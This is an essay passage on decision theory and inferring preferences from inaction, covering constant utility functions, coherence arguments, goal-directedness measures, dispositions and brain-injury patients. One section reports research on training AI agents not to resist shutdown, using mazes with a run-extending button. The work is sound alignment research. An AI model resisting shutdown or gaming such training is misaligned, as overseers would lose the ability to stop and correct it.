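An agent with a constant utility function maximises expected utility whatever it does. If every outcome has a utility of 5, then doing nothing, running in circles and painting the house all have an expected utility of 5. A constant function therefore doesn't imply that an agent will stay still, though the participant who compared the rock to a Rorschach test wrote that a rock with such a function would never act "out of indifference".

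AI Impacts describes a creature that twitches constantly. The creature might want to make exactly those twitches, or it might be indifferent between all outcomes. Total indifference is therefore as consistent with constant movement as with a rock's stillness.

People sometimes describe deep apathy as having a utility function that is zero everywhere. Total indifference permits random behaviour but doesn't require it, so someone in one online discussion went too far in objecting that a person who valued every action equally would behave completely at random, which nobody does. Someone else suggested that an apathetic person looks at the options, cares about none of them, and does nothing, possibly because it is easiest. The reply was that such a person still cares about things being easy.

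On this view, apathetic people have lost much of their desire for things they used to want, but not their dislike of effort. Suppose an apple has a utility of 10 for Ben and the walk to the kitchen to get it has a utility of −1. He gains 9 by going, so he goes. If apathy reduces the apple's utility to 0.5 and the walk's is still −1, he stays in bed. But if apathy shrinks both by the same factor, to 0.5 and −0.05, he still gains 0.45 by going. Multiplying all his utilities by a positive number, however small, never changes what he should do. If the number is zero, all his options tie, and he may do anything.

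A designer who wants an agent to do nothing can't ensure this just by giving it a constant utility function, because its behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose a program scores ten possible actions, including doing nothing, and takes the first action on its list with the highest score. If all the scores are equal, it does nothing only if that option comes first on the list. If the program instead breaks ties at random, the chance that it does nothing five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. The designer could add a rule that the agent does nothing whenever there is a tie, but then the rule produces the inaction, and the constant function only ensures that the rule always applies.

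The designer could instead make the agent prefer inaction, but its behavior would depend on how inaction is scored. Suppose it gets one point for each minute in which it does nothing. If it expects a visitor to make it work for ten minutes tomorrow, it gains by spending one minute today locking the door. Suppose instead it gets a single point only if it never acts. Then it has no reason to lock the door, because doing so would lose the point. But if it ever acts, perhaps through a fault, it can no longer get the point, so all its remaining policies tie and it may do anything from then on.

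An empty ranking doesn't guarantee inaction. If an agent may choose any option unless it prefers another, an empty ranking permits every choice, just as total indifference does. In Gerasimou's indecisiveness model, however, an agent defers unless it considers one option at least as good as all the others. Under that rule, a totally indifferent agent always chooses something, while an agent with an empty ranking defers whenever it has two or more options. So if constant deferral is evidence for either ranking, it favours the empty one, provided that the agent follows this rule and that deferring isn't itself one of the options it ranks.

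### Fitting a utility function and having one

If a utility function only has to fit an agent's behaviour, a constant function always works, as Danan pointed out, whether the agent is a rock, a twitching creature or a chess player. One writer on coherence theorems wanted the theorems to explain in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser and a rock doesn't. A constant function can't explain this difference, because it fits both.

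A function that gives higher numbers to places with more sugar does better for the bacterium, because it predicts which way the bacterium will tend to swim and that it will change direction if someone moves the sugar. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's rock, one participant proposed a similar test, in which a cell wants something if it moves to compensate when someone interferes with the process by which it gets that thing. By contrast, a rock that someone moves from a shelf to the floor stays there.

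Thornley told Yudkowsky that an agent can be an expected utility maximiser only if it can be represented as one. The rock shows why this condition is necessary but not sufficient. It can be represented as indifferent, but only because the person representing it adds a tie wherever it has no preference. Iris, by contrast, compared apples and bananas and judged them equal. If she also ranks every gamble between them as equal, she has a constant utility function over the two fruits, whether or not she ever picks one up.

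## How much does constant inaction tell an observer?

A constant utility function fits any behaviour. For any agent, there is also a utility function that makes what it did strictly better than anything else it could have done. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used functions of this second kind to argue that knowing an agent maximises expected utility tells us very little about it.

### A utility function for every behaviour

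Suppose Hugo sits beside a bowl of apples for five mornings and does nothing. Suppose also that each morning scores 1 if he does what he in fact does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing every morning earns 5 points, and every other sequence earns fewer. If Hugo had taken an apple on Tuesday and juggled on Thursday, the same method would have given that sequence 5 points.

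The recipe can fail if Hugo's actions affect how many mornings he has to earn points. If taking a pill on the first morning gave him ten extra mornings, he would lose one point and gain ten, so doing nothing throughout would no longer be best. We can fix this by awarding no more points after the first morning he departs from his actual behavior.

These scores depend on Hugo's whole history, including his own actions. Suppose a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. She ends up where she started with less money, much like Faye after her three trades. But as AI Impacts points out, she may have wanted to visit Paris and then come home. If agents can value whole histories, any series of trades might be what they wanted.

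*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't imply that an agent is goal-directed. Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition and gave examples of agents that seem to lack goals. These include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A", and Hugo would have worked equally well.

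Shah was arguing against the view that a machine's intelligence alone implies it will have goals. He thought engineers would probably build machines with goals anyway, but he based this on considerations about engineers rather than on theorems.

He also pointed out that a utility function normally shortens a description. Listing someone's preferences among ten fruits pair by pair takes 45 comparisons, while a utility function needs only ten numbers. The function built from Hugo's behaviour doesn't shorten the description, because nobody can write it down without first writing down what Hugo does.

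### Restricting what the utilities are about

John Wentworth thinks Shah's observation is misleading if taken by itself. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, he and Lorell say that coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over specific things, such as the state of the world at a later time. They compare this with electric fields. One can produce any field by arranging charges, but only some fields are possible in empty space away from the charges. Similarly, any behaviour could be optimal for Hugo if he may care about his own movements, but some behaviour may not be if he cares only about something further away, such as how much money he will have next month.

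Suppose somebody offers Hugo a free pound every morning and he never takes it. If his utility depends only on his money, and more is always better, then doing nothing is not optimal. Both assumptions are necessary. Without the second, he might prefer having exactly the sum he has now.

One commenter on the toy theorem objected that its result depends entirely on such restrictions. With a strange enough choice of outcomes, everything optimises something, and the theorem doesn't determine which outcomes to choose. In an earlier exchange with Shah, Wentworth had argued that the choice is often easy in practice because resources are limited everywhere. For example, the claim that the bacterium *E. coli* uses its limited resources efficiently when searching for food could turn out to be false.

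A rock has only one way to behave, so no claim about what it maximises could turn out to be false. Hugo, like the bacterium, has more than one. He could have taken the pound and didn't, so the claim that he maximises his money is false.

Shah accepted most of this. He agreed that the claim has content once we know what a particular system would do in other circumstances, or what resources it needs. He still denied that anyone could derive this content from the idea of an intelligent agent alone.

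A later critic thought training would supply the missing restriction. If a programmer trains an agent by grading the outcomes it produces, running in circles will get poor grades, so the agent is unlikely to end up valuing it for its own sake. Another participant accepted this argument but said it adds a premise about where the agent came from. That premise would help an observer interpret inaction. If Hugo were a program trained to collect apples, his stillness would more likely come from a fault than from a desire to sit still.

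### Two parked cars

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, has two other objections to Shah's argument. One is that it concerns only what is logically possible. Even if any behaviour is possible for an agent that maximises expected utility, some behaviour may be much more likely than the rest.

Her other objection is that an agent can look coherent without being so. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy sitting there. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. Neither car moves, so the same utility function would fit both. But the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement, and when they do, they will probably drive off.

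Grace suspects that an agent that resolves its inner conflicts will usually want roughly what it wanted before, only more consistently. It is unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of its own movements, or being indifferent to everything. So although Shah's function fits Hugo, Grace would consider it an improbable account of what Hugo wants.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this reply relies on an idea that nobody has made clear. He distinguishes behavioural maximisation, where the utility function is defined only by what the agent does, from maximisation that also depends on the agent's internal features. Shah showed that every agent is a maximiser in the behavioural sense. Grace needs the internal sense, but as an example of what might count as a preference inside a creature, she mentions a tendency to produce certain actions, which is again about behaviour.

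Ngo compared utility with the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so health points correspond to something real. But an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a proof that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but did not agree that it would help them build livers.

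The example of the parked cars makes the internal sense look clearer than it is, because each car contains two people who could tell an observer what they want. If a single agent sits still and says nothing, an observer would need to know which parts of it to examine and what a conflict between them would look like.

### How many utility functions does inaction rule out?

We can make Grace's point about probability exact in a simple case. Suppose doing nothing leads to one outcome, and Hugo could have brought about any of k others. An observer who knows nothing about his tastes treats the k + 1 utilities as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is as likely as any other to have the highest utility. So the probability that doing nothing is best is

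1/(k + 1)

Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If doing nothing has utility x, each alternative is worse with probability x, and all k are worse with probability xᵏ. Averaging xᵏ over all values of x from 0 to 1 gives the overall probability, 1/(k + 1).

An observer can learn a lot from an agent that always declines, depending on how many options the agent has. With k = 0, Hugo has only one option, so the observer learns nothing from his inaction. With k = 9, his inaction rules out nine tenths of the utility functions that the observer considered possible.

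Even with k = 9, the observer learns only which outcome Hugo ranks first. Of the 3,628,800 ways to rank ten outcomes without ties, 362,880 put doing nothing first, and his inaction doesn't show which of them is his.

The calculation also assumes that Hugo picks whatever he ranks highest. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he would do nothing whatever his options were. Perhaps he is totally indifferent and breaks every tie by sitting still, or perhaps he is too ill to care. After watching him do nothing, the observer should raise this probability to

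0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/(k + 1))

| Other outcomes available (k) | Probability that doing nothing is best, if he picks what he ranks highest | Probability that he would do nothing whatever his options were, after the observer sees him do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 10% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 34% |
| 99 | 1/100 | 84% |

The more things Hugo turns down, the less his refusals may depend on what he is offered. If he declines one apple, he probably doesn't want it, but after he has declined 99 different things, the observer should suspect that he would have declined anything.

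The results depend on treating the utilities as independent. If the nine alternatives are almost identical apples, Hugo will like them about equally. He then effectively has one alternative, so the probability that doing nothing is best is close to 1/2, not 1/10. Doing nothing also saves effort, so its utility may tend to be higher than that of the alternatives. In that case, inaction is less surprising and an observer learns less from it.

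Watching for longer may not help either. If Hugo's tastes are fixed and he never makes mistakes, he will refuse the same apple tomorrow for the same reason, and the observer will learn nothing new. Repetition does help to rule out chance, since someone who decided by tossing a coin would leave the apple five mornings in a row only once in 32 times.

The same method shows what Shah and Wentworth each got right. If Hugo can either take an apple or do nothing on each of five mornings, there are 32 possible histories. If each history's utility is drawn independently from the same distribution, doing nothing on all five mornings has a 1/32 chance of being best, as does every other history. As Shah argued, an observer who knew only that Hugo maximised such a function could not predict what he would do.

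Suppose Hugo's utility depends only on whether he has had at least one apple by the end of the week. There are only two outcomes, and the only way to have no apple is to do nothing every morning. Doing nothing all week is then best with probability 1/2, and the observer should expect it much more than any other single history. Making utility depend only on the outcome therefore produces a prediction, as Wentworth said it could.

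### Measuring goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They don't assume that the agent is good at pursuing its goal, only that its behaviour is related to the goal in some way. They compute the number as follows:

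1. Choose a utility function that the agent might be pursuing.
2. For each level of expected utility the agent could reach, find the most random way of behaving that reaches it.
3. See how well each of these predicts what the agent actually does, and keep the best.
4. Subtract how well one could predict the agent by treating all its actions as equally likely.

If q is the probability that a prediction gives to an action, and the agent has n actions to choose from at that step, the score is the largest achievable value of

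the expected sum, over all steps, of log q − log(1/n)

where the logarithms are natural ones. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives an 80 per cent chance to moving towards the cheese, and its average logarithm is −0.50. Treating both directions as equally likely gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two actions.

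MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always at least zero and at most the sum of log n over all steps. An agent reaches the maximum if its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for the chosen utility function.

If Hugo has only one available action on each of five mornings, the maximum score is 5 × log 1 = 0, so he scores 0 for every utility function, even though they all fit him perfectly. Suppose instead that he has four actions each morning: do nothing, wave, whistle or take an apple. The maximum is then 5 × log 4 = 6.93, but his score for doing nothing depends on what the utility function is about.

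| Hugo's actions each morning | What the utility function is about | Score for doing nothing on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Anything | 0 |
| Do nothing, wave, whistle, take an apple | How often he does nothing | 5 × log 4 = 6.93 |
| The same four | How many apples he takes | 5 × log(4/3) = 1.44 |
| The same four | Whether it rains | 0 |

In the third row, Hugo could leave the apples alone by waving or whistling just as well as by doing nothing. If we suppose only that he wants to take no apples, we should expect him to do nothing with probability 1/3. If he chose at random, the probability would be 1/4, so the supposition helps us predict what he does only a little. In the last row he scores 0 because he can't affect the weather.

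A constant utility function always scores 0 too. Under it, every way of behaving has the same expected utility, and the most random way is to choose all actions with equal probability, which predicts no better than chance. Treating Hugo as indifferent therefore can't give him a positive score.

It also distinguishes the bacterium from the rock, which scores 0 for every utility function. If the bacterium had to choose between two directions and swam towards sugar as reliably as the mouse moves towards cheese, it would score 0.19 for each choice.

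The second row contains Shah's problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic agent gets the maximum score if its utility function can be about its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards other things, such as states of the environment. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. This would work against a function that rewards one exact series of twitches, but less well against one that rewards doing nothing, because that is about as simple as a utility function can be.

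A measure that leaves out an agent's own actions can also miss a real goal. A guard on parade may care only about standing still. If we measure only how his behaviour affects the world around him, he may score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't necessarily mean an agent has no goals.

Another limitation is that the score has no sign. An agent that does as badly as possible at something scores as high as one that does as well as possible, because neither result is likely to be an accident. Hugo scores 1.44 whether we suppose he wants no apples or wants as many as he can get and always fails. One could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance, but the measure would still describe only Hugo's behaviour, which fits both a man who dislikes apples and one who likes them but acts against his own desires.

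Inaction also tends to serve goals that are easy to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues studied an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when there was one goal square, 16.8 when there were three, and 18.9 when there were four. An observer learns less from success when there are more ways to succeed. If Hugo wants to avoid breaking a vase, he can sit still, but he can also read a book or go for a walk.

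### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from Dennett but ask how probable it is that a system is an agent. They describe a device directly, by what it does in response to each input, and an agent by the function it optimises. If both kinds of description are equally probable at the start, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

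We can try this on Hugo's five mornings with four actions, using the kind of models that Orseau and colleagues use for objects moving around a grid. Assume that his surroundings always look the same. A device takes each of the four actions with some fixed but unknown probability, and all combinations of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The chance that it does nothing is 1/4 on the first morning, 2/5 on the second once we have seen it do nothing, and so on:

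D = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56

An agent takes a best action except when it makes a mistake, and its rate of mistakes is also unknown. If its goal is to do nothing, then

A = 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6

and the probability that Hugo is an agent is about 90 per cent.

Suppose the goal is instead to leave the apples alone. Doing nothing, waving and whistling are then equally good, so an agent would choose to do nothing only a third of the time. This gives A = 1/6 × (1/3)⁵ = 1/1458, and the probability that Hugo is an agent falls to about 4 per cent. The probability is the same if the goal is to take apples, because doing nothing is then one of three equally bad mistakes. If Hugo has only one action, agents and devices are both certain to do it, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

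The 90 per cent figure is biased towards the agent because we gave the agent exactly the right goal, while the device could have favoured any of the four actions. A fairer comparison would give longer descriptions a lower starting probability. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues halve this probability for every extra bit needed to write the description.

This favours whichever kind of description is simpler. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. But a mechanical description of the neural network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it turns on the heating when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are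 about equally simple.

The shortest description of an agent that never acts is "it does nothing." Adding a goal, such as "it wants to do nothing," makes the description no shorter and adds no predictions. So even if Hugo has a goal, an observer who sees only his inaction has little reason to describe him as an agent.

### How hard is the test to fail?

Economists face the same problem when they test whether people's choices fit a ranking. A shopper fails the test if she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, and at another time buys the second when she could have afforded the first. Suppose her income rises every week, prices stay the same, and she always spends everything. She could never have afforded a later week's basket in an earlier week, so she passes the test whatever she buys.

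In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring how demanding such a test is by simulating shoppers who buy at random and counting how many fail. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford suggested a related score in 2011, based on an idea of Reinhard Selten's. A person gets 1 for passing or 0 for failing, minus the proportion of all possible behaviour that would pass. The shopper with the rising income gets 1 − 1 = 0, because all possible behaviour would pass.

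An agent with one option also gets 0, since it can't fail. The score of an agent that always declines depends on whether we count doing nothing as a choice. Suppose someone offers Hugo an apple on Monday, a banana on Tuesday and his pick of the two on Wednesday, and he can do nothing on any day. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways he could respond. Five of them fit a strict ranking of the apple, the banana and doing nothing:

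| Ranking, best first | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, then the fruits in either order | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Apple, banana, nothing | apple | banana | apple |
| Banana, apple, nothing | apple | banana | banana |
| Apple, nothing, banana | apple | nothing | apple |
| Banana, nothing, apple | nothing | banana | banana |

If Hugo does nothing on all three days, he passes a test that most possible behaviour would fail, and he scores 1 − 5/12 = 7/12. By this measure, he is as consistent as someone who always takes the apple when it is offered.

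If we follow Gerasimou and treat doing nothing as making no choice, Hugo has no choices left to test, so he can't fail and his score is 0. Whether his three days of inaction are fairly strong evidence of a consistent ranking or no evidence depends on whether we count doing nothing as a choice.

The score can also be negative. If somebody offers him a free pound, and the theory under test is that he prefers more money to less, only one of his two possible responses would pass. If he does nothing, he fails and scores 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. Inaction can therefore count against a specific claim about what an agent wants, but never against the claim that the agent wants something.

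### Changing the circumstances

To calculate any of these scores, an observer has to know what Hugo does, what else he could have done, and what would have happened if he had. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, for this reason, an observer can't compute their measure just by watching and has to be able to run other policies in the same environment.

Their measure also covers only the circumstances that an agent meets. They suggest that changing those circumstances might help to separate an agent's real goals from ones that happen to fit its behaviour so far. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, derives bounds on how well an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in old ones, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

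Grace's parked cars show how a change might help an observer. Suppose someone tells both couples about a mountain with a beach at its foot. The couple who couldn't agree may set off at once, while the contented couple stay where they are. But if neither car ever moves, whatever the couples are told, the observer will have to look inside the cars to tell them apart. MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that studying a system's internal mechanisms could reveal goals that its behaviour doesn't, though they think such methods are still at an early stage for neural networks.

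## Can an agent have preferences it never gets to act on?

Suppose Mira likes bananas more than apples. Every morning somebody puts one of each in the next room, but her door is always locked. She would take the banana if she could get to it.

On the choice-based account, every ranking of the two fruits fits Mira equally well, because she has never chosen between them. This is hard to accept, since locking a door doesn't normally change what the person behind it likes to eat. The other two accounts avoid the problem. On the mental-state account, Mira's preference is in her mind, where the lock can't affect it. On the dispositional account, she prefers the banana because she would choose it if she had the choice. But defenders of this account have to say which imaginary choice they mean, because under some of them anything would count as having a preference.

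### What the agent would choose

Ramsey proposed, as a law of psychology, that people act as if they calculated expected values. Somebody who is unsure whether a box contains a banana acts as if they multiplied the banana's value by a fraction, which Ramsey called their degree of belief that the banana is there. As Elliott points out, Ramsey meant the law to hold only in suitable circumstances, and Walley made the same qualification when he described how beliefs and values produce actions. A locked door is not a suitable circumstance, so neither Ramsey nor Walley would have to conclude from Mira's inaction that she doesn't value the fruit.

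In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) say that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, that is, every time. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random. They think this matches how we talk about people. If someone picks X every time, we say that she prefers it, and if she picks it 60 per cent of the time, we are inclined to say that she has no preference. They also want a behavioural definition because they are trying to train AI systems that don't resist shutdown. They propose training a system to choose at random between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one.

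Experiments with simple programs show how much claims about an agent's preferences can depend on what it would choose. Researchers trained the programs to move around small mazes, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed the end of the run. In one maze, the programs consistently chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the long run with the better coin and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another maze, programs chose at random between a long run and a short run that each had a coin worth 1.

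A single agent that made all these choices would have preferential gaps, because it would prefer one long run to the other but have no preference between the short run and either long run. But Thornley and colleagues trained a separate program for each maze, so no program faced all three choices. They expect that one program trained on several mazes would choose the same way. Their conclusion that the training produces incomplete preferences therefore relies partly on choices nobody has yet observed.

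By their definition, Mira prefers the banana if she would take it whenever she could choose between the two fruits. The lock makes no difference, because it only keeps her from having that choice. But if she were indifferent and always broke ties in favour of bananas, her habit would wrongly count as a preference, which is the problem Danan studied.

### A program with no output

A simpler case than Mira is a chess program that counts a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. It estimates how likely each result is after each legal move, then selects the move with the highest expected score. It sends this move to a socket meant for a robot arm, but nobody ever plugs one in.

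Suppose the agent has three possible moves in a game position. The table gives each move's score, and the score it would have if somebody changed the value of a draw.

| Move | Chances of a win, a draw and a loss | Score if a draw counts as 1/2 | Score if a draw counts as 0.9 | Score if a draw counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance a pawn | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Trade queens | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
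| Sacrifice a knight | 45%, 0%, 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A chess program that selects a pawn move but has no arm to make it would advance the pawn if someone connected an arm. The same three values for a win, a draw and a loss would explain this move and the moves it would make in other positions. The arm contains no information about chess, so whatever explains the moves must already be in the program. This is a good reason to say that the disconnected program has a utility function over the results of the game.

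If somebody instead changed the value of a draw to 0.9, the program would select the queen trade, and if they changed it to 0, it would select the knight sacrifice. But these are facts about different programs that somebody could make by editing this one. If they counted toward this program's preferences, it would have every utility function at once. A rock would too, because an engineer could hollow it out and put a chess computer inside. If the engineer only attached an arm to the rock, the arm would never move.

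The line between restoring an output and altering a program isn't always this clear. Suppose the program lists moves from the highest score to the lowest. One arm plays the first move on any list it receives, and another plays the last. Neither arm alters the program, but the program would play to lose with the second. If the engineers designed the socket for the first kind of arm, or have connected copies of the program to such arms, it is natural to say that only the first arm restores the output. If the program had no designer and no copies, nothing might settle whether its scores measure how good a result is or how bad. A draw would be halfway between a win and a loss on either reading.

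### Dispositions that fail to show

Philosophers have met a similar problem with wires. On a simple analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it if a conductor touched it. In "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994), C. B. Martin imagined a counterexample, a device called an electro-fink that detects when a conductor touches the wire. On one setting, it instantly makes a dead wire live, so current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead until then. On the reverse setting, it instantly makes a live wire dead, so no current would flow, even though the wire is live until something touches it.

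Offering a choice can create a preference or remove one. Noel has never formed a view about apples and bananas. If somebody offered him both, he might think about them for the first time and come to prefer apples. He would then choose the apple, even though he has no preference now. Conversely, if the chess program erased its own numbers as soon as somebody plugged in an arm, the arm would never move, even though the program had ranked the pawn move highest until then.

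David Lewis proposed a repair in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). Roughly, a thing has a disposition if some feature of its own make-up would, if kept for long enough, combine with the test to cause the response. So we should ask what the arm would do if the program kept its numbers, and it would advance the pawn. In Noel's case, we should ask whether anything already in him would settle the choice. If he has always liked crisp food, perhaps he preferred apples without having noticed it, but if he would have to acquire a new taste first, he had no such preference.

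In "Dispositions and Antidotes" (1998), Alexander Bird objected that a thing can keep its make-up and still not respond. If someone swallows poison and then takes an antidote, the poison may do no harm, even though its chemistry hasn't changed and it is still poison. The lock on Mira's door works like an antidote, because it leaves her tastes unchanged but stops them from having their usual effect.

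A defender of the dispositional account could add that Mira would take the banana if nothing interfered, but would then need an independent way to identify interference. If interference means whatever stops her from taking what she prefers, the definition is circular. If it means anything that stops her from taking the banana, she would count as preferring the banana whatever her tastes were.

A lock is an easy case because it is outside Mira. Suppose the door is open, but a fierce dog is asleep in the corridor. The dog changes her options, and she may prefer staying in her room to getting the banana and risking a bite. Now suppose there is no dog, but she has a phobia of corridors. One could call her fear an obstacle to getting what she wants, or say that avoiding corridors is part of what she wants. If we imagine removing the phobia, then her laziness, and then her dislike of getting up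 early, we are altering the program rather than just opening a door.

### Patients who answer in a scanner

Some people with severe brain injuries can't show what they understand by moving or speaking. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a medical review, describes a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury, showing no outward sign of awareness. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues put her in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced a distinct pattern of brain activity, similar to that in healthy volunteers.

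Brain activity alone wouldn't show that a patient was cooperating. *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury* explains that a sound or a touch can cause activity without any cooperation, so the researchers test for awareness with commands. In their tennis task, the patient has to keep imagining the game until a recorded voice tells her to relax.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of results, from 353 adults at six centres. At the bedside, 241 showed no response to commands. Sixty of the 241 (25%) nevertheless responded to commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" in an fMRI scanner or on an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Just over half of these 60 had shown another sign of awareness at the bedside, such as following something with their eyes.

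The 25 per cent figure is not an estimate for all such patients. The share ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across the centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently. Patients with long-standing injuries could take part only if they had survived and had access to a specialised centre.

A patient who doesn't respond in the scanner may still understand. Of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) also did so on fMRI or EEG. The fMRI and EEG tasks don't require movement, but Bodien and colleagues suggest that they may take more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand does. The team also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, which made real responses easier to miss.

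A few patients have done more than follow commands. *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, another review, reports a study in which five of 54 patients could change their brain activity at will, and one of them answered questions by using two kinds of imagery. According to *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*, researchers have checked this method by asking patients about their own lives and confirming the answers with the patients' families.

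Imagining tennis on request has most of the features of an act, even though these patients appear never to act. The patient can comply with the request or ignore it. To comply, she has to understand it and keep up the effort, and her answer can affect what doctors do next. Only bodily movement is missing. If mental acts count as acts, she has acted, and the scanner has let her act affect the world, as plugging in an arm would for the chess program.

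The evidence therefore doesn't show that an agent can have preferences without ever acting. But the patient presumably understood speech the day before her scan too, and would have answered if somebody had given her a way. An observer who took her stillness as a sign that she had nothing to say would have been wrong. Both the dispositional and the mental-state accounts can explain this, so the case doesn't decide between them.

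Following a command also doesn't show how a patient ranks outcomes, so researchers would have to ask about her preferences. They could in principle build a utility scale from yes-or-no answers by asking her to compare outcomes with gambles, as in the holiday example. If each answer halved the range in which an outcome's utility could lie, five answers would narrow it to 1/32 of the scale. At five and a half minutes per answer, the length of one of the imagery tasks in *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury*, she would have to concentrate for nearly half an hour.

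### The Zen monk

Unlike Mira, who has preferences but can't act on them, Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk can act but has no preferences. He gazes across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. Offering him a bet on this would be pointless, because he is indifferent among all things. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that if such a monk is even conceptually possible, it is a mistake to define degrees of belief in terms of preferences.

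The argument is about beliefs. If the monk's beliefs never affect his choices, something else must make them the beliefs they are. Perhaps something similar could make a state a desire, even if that state never affected a choice.

In reply, Elliott first imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who are both indifferent to everything but have different beliefs. Zee thinks rain is 90 per cent likely, and Zed thinks it is 10 per cent likely. Both rank a bet on rain equal to a bet against it, so they have the same preferences. An agent's preferences at a given time therefore don't always determine its beliefs. This refutes the view that beliefs are nothing more than current preferences, which Elliott is happy to reject, though he doubts that many people have held it. Ramsey and Savage, for example, offered ways to measure beliefs only for agents whose preferences meet conditions that the monk's don't.

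Elliott thinks the monk is probably possible, despite the common objection that he would surely rather see an end to suffering than be kicked in the shins. Elliott also thinks the problem remains even if the monk is impossible. Suppose Zee and Zed both prefer not being kicked, and Zed now thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. They may still rank a few prospects in the same order despite their different beliefs, because one strict preference isn't enough to reveal an exact probability, as with Sally's bets on rain. Elliott calls this the non-denominational monk problem because it arises for people who aren't monks.

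Lewis suggested looking beyond an agent's current preferences to how they would change if it received new evidence. This often helps, but not with the original Zee and Zed, who would remain indifferent to every bet whatever they learned about the weather. Lewis also suggested attributing beliefs that make sense for someone who has lived the agent's life. But Zee and Zed may have lived the same life and seen the same evidence. A referee pointed out to Elliott that one of them may then be irrational, but irrational beliefs still count as beliefs.

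Elliott therefore proposes that we hold the monks' beliefs fixed and imagine different desires. Suppose both came to value an apple at 1, a banana at 0 and a cherry at 0.9. Now consider a bet that yields an apple if it rains and a banana if it doesn't. For Zee this bet is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

so he ranks it equal to the cherry. For Zed it is worth 0.1, so he prefers the cherry. The difference between their beliefs was there all along, but it made no difference to their preferences while they wanted nothing.

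Elliott explains the method with an imaginary robot called Robo, whose behaviour depends on the states of two compartments in his head, labelled "bel" and "des". Different combinations of states sometimes produce the same behaviour, so nobody can work out what a state means from a single action. But engineers can keep the bel compartment in one state, put the des compartment into every possible state, and record the resulting preferences. They can compare this record with what decision theory predicts for each possible set of beliefs. If different beliefs always produce different records, at most one set of beliefs fits. Elliott doesn't prove that they always do, since this depends on the correct decision theory, but examples like the bet on rain make it plausible.

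Imagining that the monk has new desires differs in an important way from altering the chess program. The engineers change Robo's desires to find out what he believes, and they leave his beliefs alone. They would learn nothing about his actual desires this way. Similarly, anyone who wants to know what the chess program values can give it an arm and put it in new positions, but must leave its three numbers unchanged.

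### What a state usually does

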